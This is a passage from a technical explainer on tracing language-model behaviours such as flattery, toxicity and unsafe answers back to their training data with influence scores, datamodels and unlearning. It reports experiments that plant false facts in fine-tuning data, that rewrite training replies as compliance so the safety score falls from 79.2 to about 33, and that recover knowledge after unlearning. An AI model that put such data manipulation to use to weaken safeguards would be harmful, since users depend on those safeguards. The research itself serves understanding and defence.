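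Scoring can also take more compute than a training run. Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *IF-GUIDE*, report that scoring a billion tokens with a 1-billion-parameter model took 145 hours on one H100. By the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token, training that model on the same tokens four times over, as they did, takes about a day. Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *DATE-LM*, a benchmark for attribution methods, spent about 10 hours comparing gradients to select data for a training stage of an hour and a half. But scoring covers every document at once, whereas a training run tests one removal. Coalson and colleagues also cut their 145 hours to 7.5, mostly by calculating the scores with a smaller model.

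### Datamodels

Andrew Ilyas and colleagues took a different approach in 2022. They trained hundreds of thousands of small image classifiers, each on a random part of the same dataset, and fitted a formula that predicts a model's output from the contents of its training set. They called this a datamodel:

g(S) = w₀ + Σ wᵢ, summed over the items i in the training set S

The weight wᵢ is the average effect of including item i when the other items are chosen at random. Suppose the two documents that each state Marie Curie's birthplace each have a 50 percent chance of being in the training set. The model answers correctly unless both are missing, and the best fit is w₀ = ¼ with a weight of ½ for each document. The datamodel therefore gives both documents a positive weight, although the leave-one-out effect of each is zero. It correctly predicts that removing both would lower the score by 1, but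 wrongly predicts that removing only one would lower it by ½.

This method fails when there are more copies. With ten such documents, each document's weight is the chance that the other nine are all missing, which is 1 in 512. Adding the ten weights gives a predicted loss of about 2 percentage points from removing all the documents, but the real loss is 100.

A formula with extra terms for combinations of examples can do better. Butler and colleagues fitted one to a set of small images and found some that duplicated each other's contribution and others that contributed more together than separately. But fitting the formula still requires some training sets with every copy of an example removed, and random selection rarely produces one.

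Datamodels require too many training runs to be practical for large language models. TRAK, a 2023 method from several of the same researchers, approximates them with a handful of trained models. It treats each network's output as a linear function of its parameters, compresses each gradient to a few thousand numbers, and applies the influence formula to this simpler, convex problem. Ilyas and Engstrom's MAGIC calculates how the result of a single training run, with its seed fixed, depends on the weight of each training item. This avoids assuming that training reached a minimum of the loss, but it still gives the slope at full weight rather than the effect of reducing the weight to zero.

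### Comparing predictions with retraining

The usual measure of success is the linear datamodeling score. A researcher draws m random subsets of the training data, S₁ to S_m, often containing half of it each. She trains models on every subset and measures the behaviour, f(S_j). She also predicts each result by adding up the attribution scores of the items in the subset, which gives g(S_j). Then

score = rank correlation between g(S₁), …, g(S_m) and f(S₁), …, f(S_m)

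A score of 1 means the predictions put the subsets in the right order, and 0 means they are no better than chance. Jiao and colleagues note that computing the score takes hundreds of retrainings, which rules it out for large models.

It also tests a different kind of removal from the one needed to trace a behaviour. A random half of the corpus nearly always contains about half of the flattering forum posts, so a method could predict well how models trained on such halves differ and still be wrong about a model trained on none of the posts.

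Jiao and colleagues tested removal more directly. They fine-tuned models on about 5,500 short facts, including some deliberately false ones, such as a claim that the Italian cheese caciocavallo came from Canada. They then picked related questions to which a model always gave the false answer. For each altered name, they removed the ten training examples that each method ranked highest and retrained the model. The table gives the percentage of answers that were still false after retraining.

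| Ranking method | Pythia, 1 billion | Llama, 1 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared words (BM25) | 17.9 | 22.2 | 27.3 |
| Similar internal activity | 13.3 | 28.3 | 20.2 |
| Gradient similarity | 12.7 | 10.2 | 1.0 |
| LESS, a refined gradient similarity | 12.4 | 14.8 | 23.0 |
| EK-FAC influence | 15.5 | 14.8 | not run |

Gradient similarity compares the directions of two gradients without using the Hessian, yet it beat EK-FAC on both smaller models. EK-FAC needed too much memory and computation to run on the largest model in this set-up. The table does not include results for removing random examples. Part of the fall from 100 percent may be unrelated to the removed examples, because the researchers chose questions that the first model always got wrong, and a newly trained model would answer some of them differently anyway.

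In another test the facts were true, and the researchers knew which examples stated them. For the Pythia model, BM25 put 78 percent of those examples among its top 50, while LESS put 17 percent there. But removing the ten examples that LESS ranked highest left the model stating 37 percent of the facts, while removing BM25's top ten left it stating 49 percent. The text that states a fact is therefore not always the text a model depends on to produce it, which is a good reason to use attribution instead of a search engine.

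The results for unsafe behaviour were less reliable. LESS separated fewer than 100 unsafe conversations from 10,000 harmless ones fairly well. When the researchers added polite refusals of unsafe requests, LESS often flagged those too, while a purpose-built safety classifier was barely affected.

Removing the 30 examples that LESS ranked highest and retraining the 8-billion-parameter model lowered its rate of fully unsafe answers on one test from 40.7 to 22.7 percent. However, a model trained on none of the unsafe conversations had a rate of 32.0 percent. Removing the 30 examples left at least 67 unsafe conversations in the training data, so it should not have worked better than removing all of them. Chance differences between training runs are a likely explanation.

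The choice of examples to represent the behaviour also matters. A chatbot's own flattering replies, where a developer would naturally start, may work poorly. When Jiao and colleagues replaced reference answers with a model's own unsafe replies, LESS's detection score on one dataset fell from 0.72 to 0.006, where 1 is perfect. Coalson and colleagues stopped using their model's own output because too little of it was toxic and it was not varied enough.

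### When whole documents are the wrong unit

In their first attempt to make a small model less toxic, Coalson and colleagues used EK-FAC to score whole documents by their influence on a public collection of toxic completions. Dropping the highest-scoring 10 percent of documents lowered toxicity by at most 10 percent, and dropping half lowered it by a third but damaged the model's fluency.

They blamed the size of the unit, so they scored each token instead. From each score they subtracted the token's influence on non-toxic completions, which removed the credit for words such as "the" that any fluent completion needs. They then favoured documents in which high-scoring tokens clustered, and trained new models of several sizes to give the selected tokens a low probability.

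For the smallest model, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic completion in 25 attempts fell from 56 to 5 percent. That model became 4 percent worse at predicting ordinary text, but a 1-billion-parameter Llama model became 29 percent worse.

The researchers' comparisons suggest that the unit was only part of the problem. When they used an ordinary toxicity classifier to choose whole documents and replaced them with clean text, the same measure fell from 56 to 30 percent, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. This comparison favours the classifier, because the researchers also used it to judge the results. Still, removing whole documents can clearly reduce toxicity, and the original influence scores were poor at choosing which ones to remove.

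The better result also came from penalising phrases, which is a different intervention from removing them because it teaches the model to avoid them. A model trained without the phrases learns nothing about them either way. The penalty's success is good evidence that the researchers found toxic tokens, but it doesn't show how toxic a model would be if it had never trained on them.

### Deleting, reweighting and rewriting

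In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) separated the choice of training examples from the changes made to them. They fine-tuned four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters on 64,000 conversations and used EK-FAC to predict which 1,600 would most strengthen a behaviour and which 1,600 would most weaken it. They then retrained with each group deleted, given double weight, or rewritten, keeping the data order fixed. Rewriting kept the user's request but replaced the reply with one that showed the behaviour or its opposite. As a control, they did the same to matched random groups.

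The main test was whether a model declines to answer questions that have no known answer. Deleting examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction to the prediction, and changing 3,200 examples instead of 1,600 did not help. Rewriting the replies in the examples so that they declined to answer worked much better. The 7-billion-parameter OLMo model originally declined 47 percent of unanswerable questions. Rewriting one or the other of the two influential groups raised this to 60 or 63 percent, while rewriting random examples raised it only to 50 percent.

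They repeated the experiment on the same model with refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the model's safety score on one of the tests, in percent. The model scored 79.2 when trained on the unaltered data.

| Change to 1,600 examples | Predicted to strengthen refusal | Predicted to weaken refusal | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 78.4 | 78.4 | 76.3 |
| Given double weight | 77.9 | 78.4 | 79.3 |
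| Rewritten as refusals | 88.0 | 83.1 | 79.5 |
| Rewritten as compliance | 33.4 | 47.1 | 34.6 |

Deleting examples from either end of the ranking produced the same score. Choosing examples by rank sometimes made little difference even when they were rewritten instead of deleted. In the last row, putting compliant replies into randomly chosen examples did almost as much damage as putting them into the most influential ones.

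Luo and colleagues conclude that influence scores can be used to find examples worth rewriting to change what a model learns, even when deleting those examples does nothing useful. This helps someone who wants to change a behaviour, but it doesn't show where the behaviour came from. Deletion leaves 62,400 other conversations and all of pretraining, any of which may teach the same behaviour. Rewriting adds 1,600 new examples, which, like Anthropic's stories about principled AIs, can change a behaviour whatever its source.

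Influence scores worked much better for choosing what to delete in Dai and colleagues' grammar experiments than in Luo and colleagues' experiments, though both removed 2.5 percent of the data. This may be partly because Dai and colleagues' models learned everything from one corpus, whereas Luo and colleagues started from pretrained models.

### Why unlearning is a poor substitute

Another shortcut is unlearning, which trains a finished model a little further so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. This takes far less compute than repeating pretraining, and it seems to allow the desired comparison between the same model with and without the data.

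After unlearning, a model may still contain information that it no longer gives in its answers. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger tested this by retraining models on some of the facts that unlearning was supposed to have removed, then asking about other removed facts that can't be deduced from the first set. The models regained 88 percent of their original accuracy on those other facts, so most of the information must have survived. The models that O'Brien and colleagues trained on filtered data, which had never learned the missing biology, were much harder to retrain.

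Unlearning can also remove too much. Matlin and colleagues cite evidence that it leaves gaps in related knowledge. Suppressing the forum posts might damage a chatbot's ability to be polite. The chatbot would then flatter less, whether or not the posts had caused the flattery.

Even perfectly precise unlearning would start from a model that the documents had already shaped. If a model learned French from a set of pages and then used its French to learn from other pages, unlearning the first set would leave it with knowledge it could never have acquired without them. Matlin and colleagues accept unlearning only as a way to screen candidates before retraining.

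### Choosing which runs to pay for

An estimate used for screening can get the size of every effect wrong and still be useful, as long as it ranks the real source among the few that the developer then tests. With ten suspected sources, testing only the top two takes 21 training runs instead of the 77 needed to test all ten. Two sources chosen at random would include the real one 20 percent of the time, so the ranking has to do considerably better than that.

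With a list this short, though, she may not need influence scores. If the behaviour appears in 690-million-parameter models, all 77 runs would take about 15,400 GPU-hours, less than a single run at 6.9 billion parameters, and they would measure the effect of removal directly. Influence scores are more useful when nobody has a good guess about which text is responsible, since they can find text that no one would have thought to search for. The developer can read the highest-ranked passages, work out what they have in common, and use that to define a source or type of text for a filter to remove.

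Before starting large runs, a researcher should check the ranking on small models by comparing the effect of removing the top-ranked group with that of removing a matched random group. The test questions should not be ones used to produce the ranking. The top-ranked group should contain the same kind of data, and make up the same share of the corpus, as the group she plans to remove later. The ranking should also beat a keyword search or a simple classifier that takes no more compute. Matlin and colleagues recommend retraining small models for another reason. If a predicted effect doesn't appear, retraining helps show whether the explanation was wrong or only the estimate.

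A ranking that passes these checks is good enough for choosing which two or three sources to leave out when training a large model. One more training run, leaving out a source of similar size ranked near the bottom, is a useful control. If that removal reduces flattery just as much, the ranking has failed at the larger scale. If none of the removals reduces flattery, the untested sources remain possible causes, as does any pair of sources that can each produce the behaviour alone.
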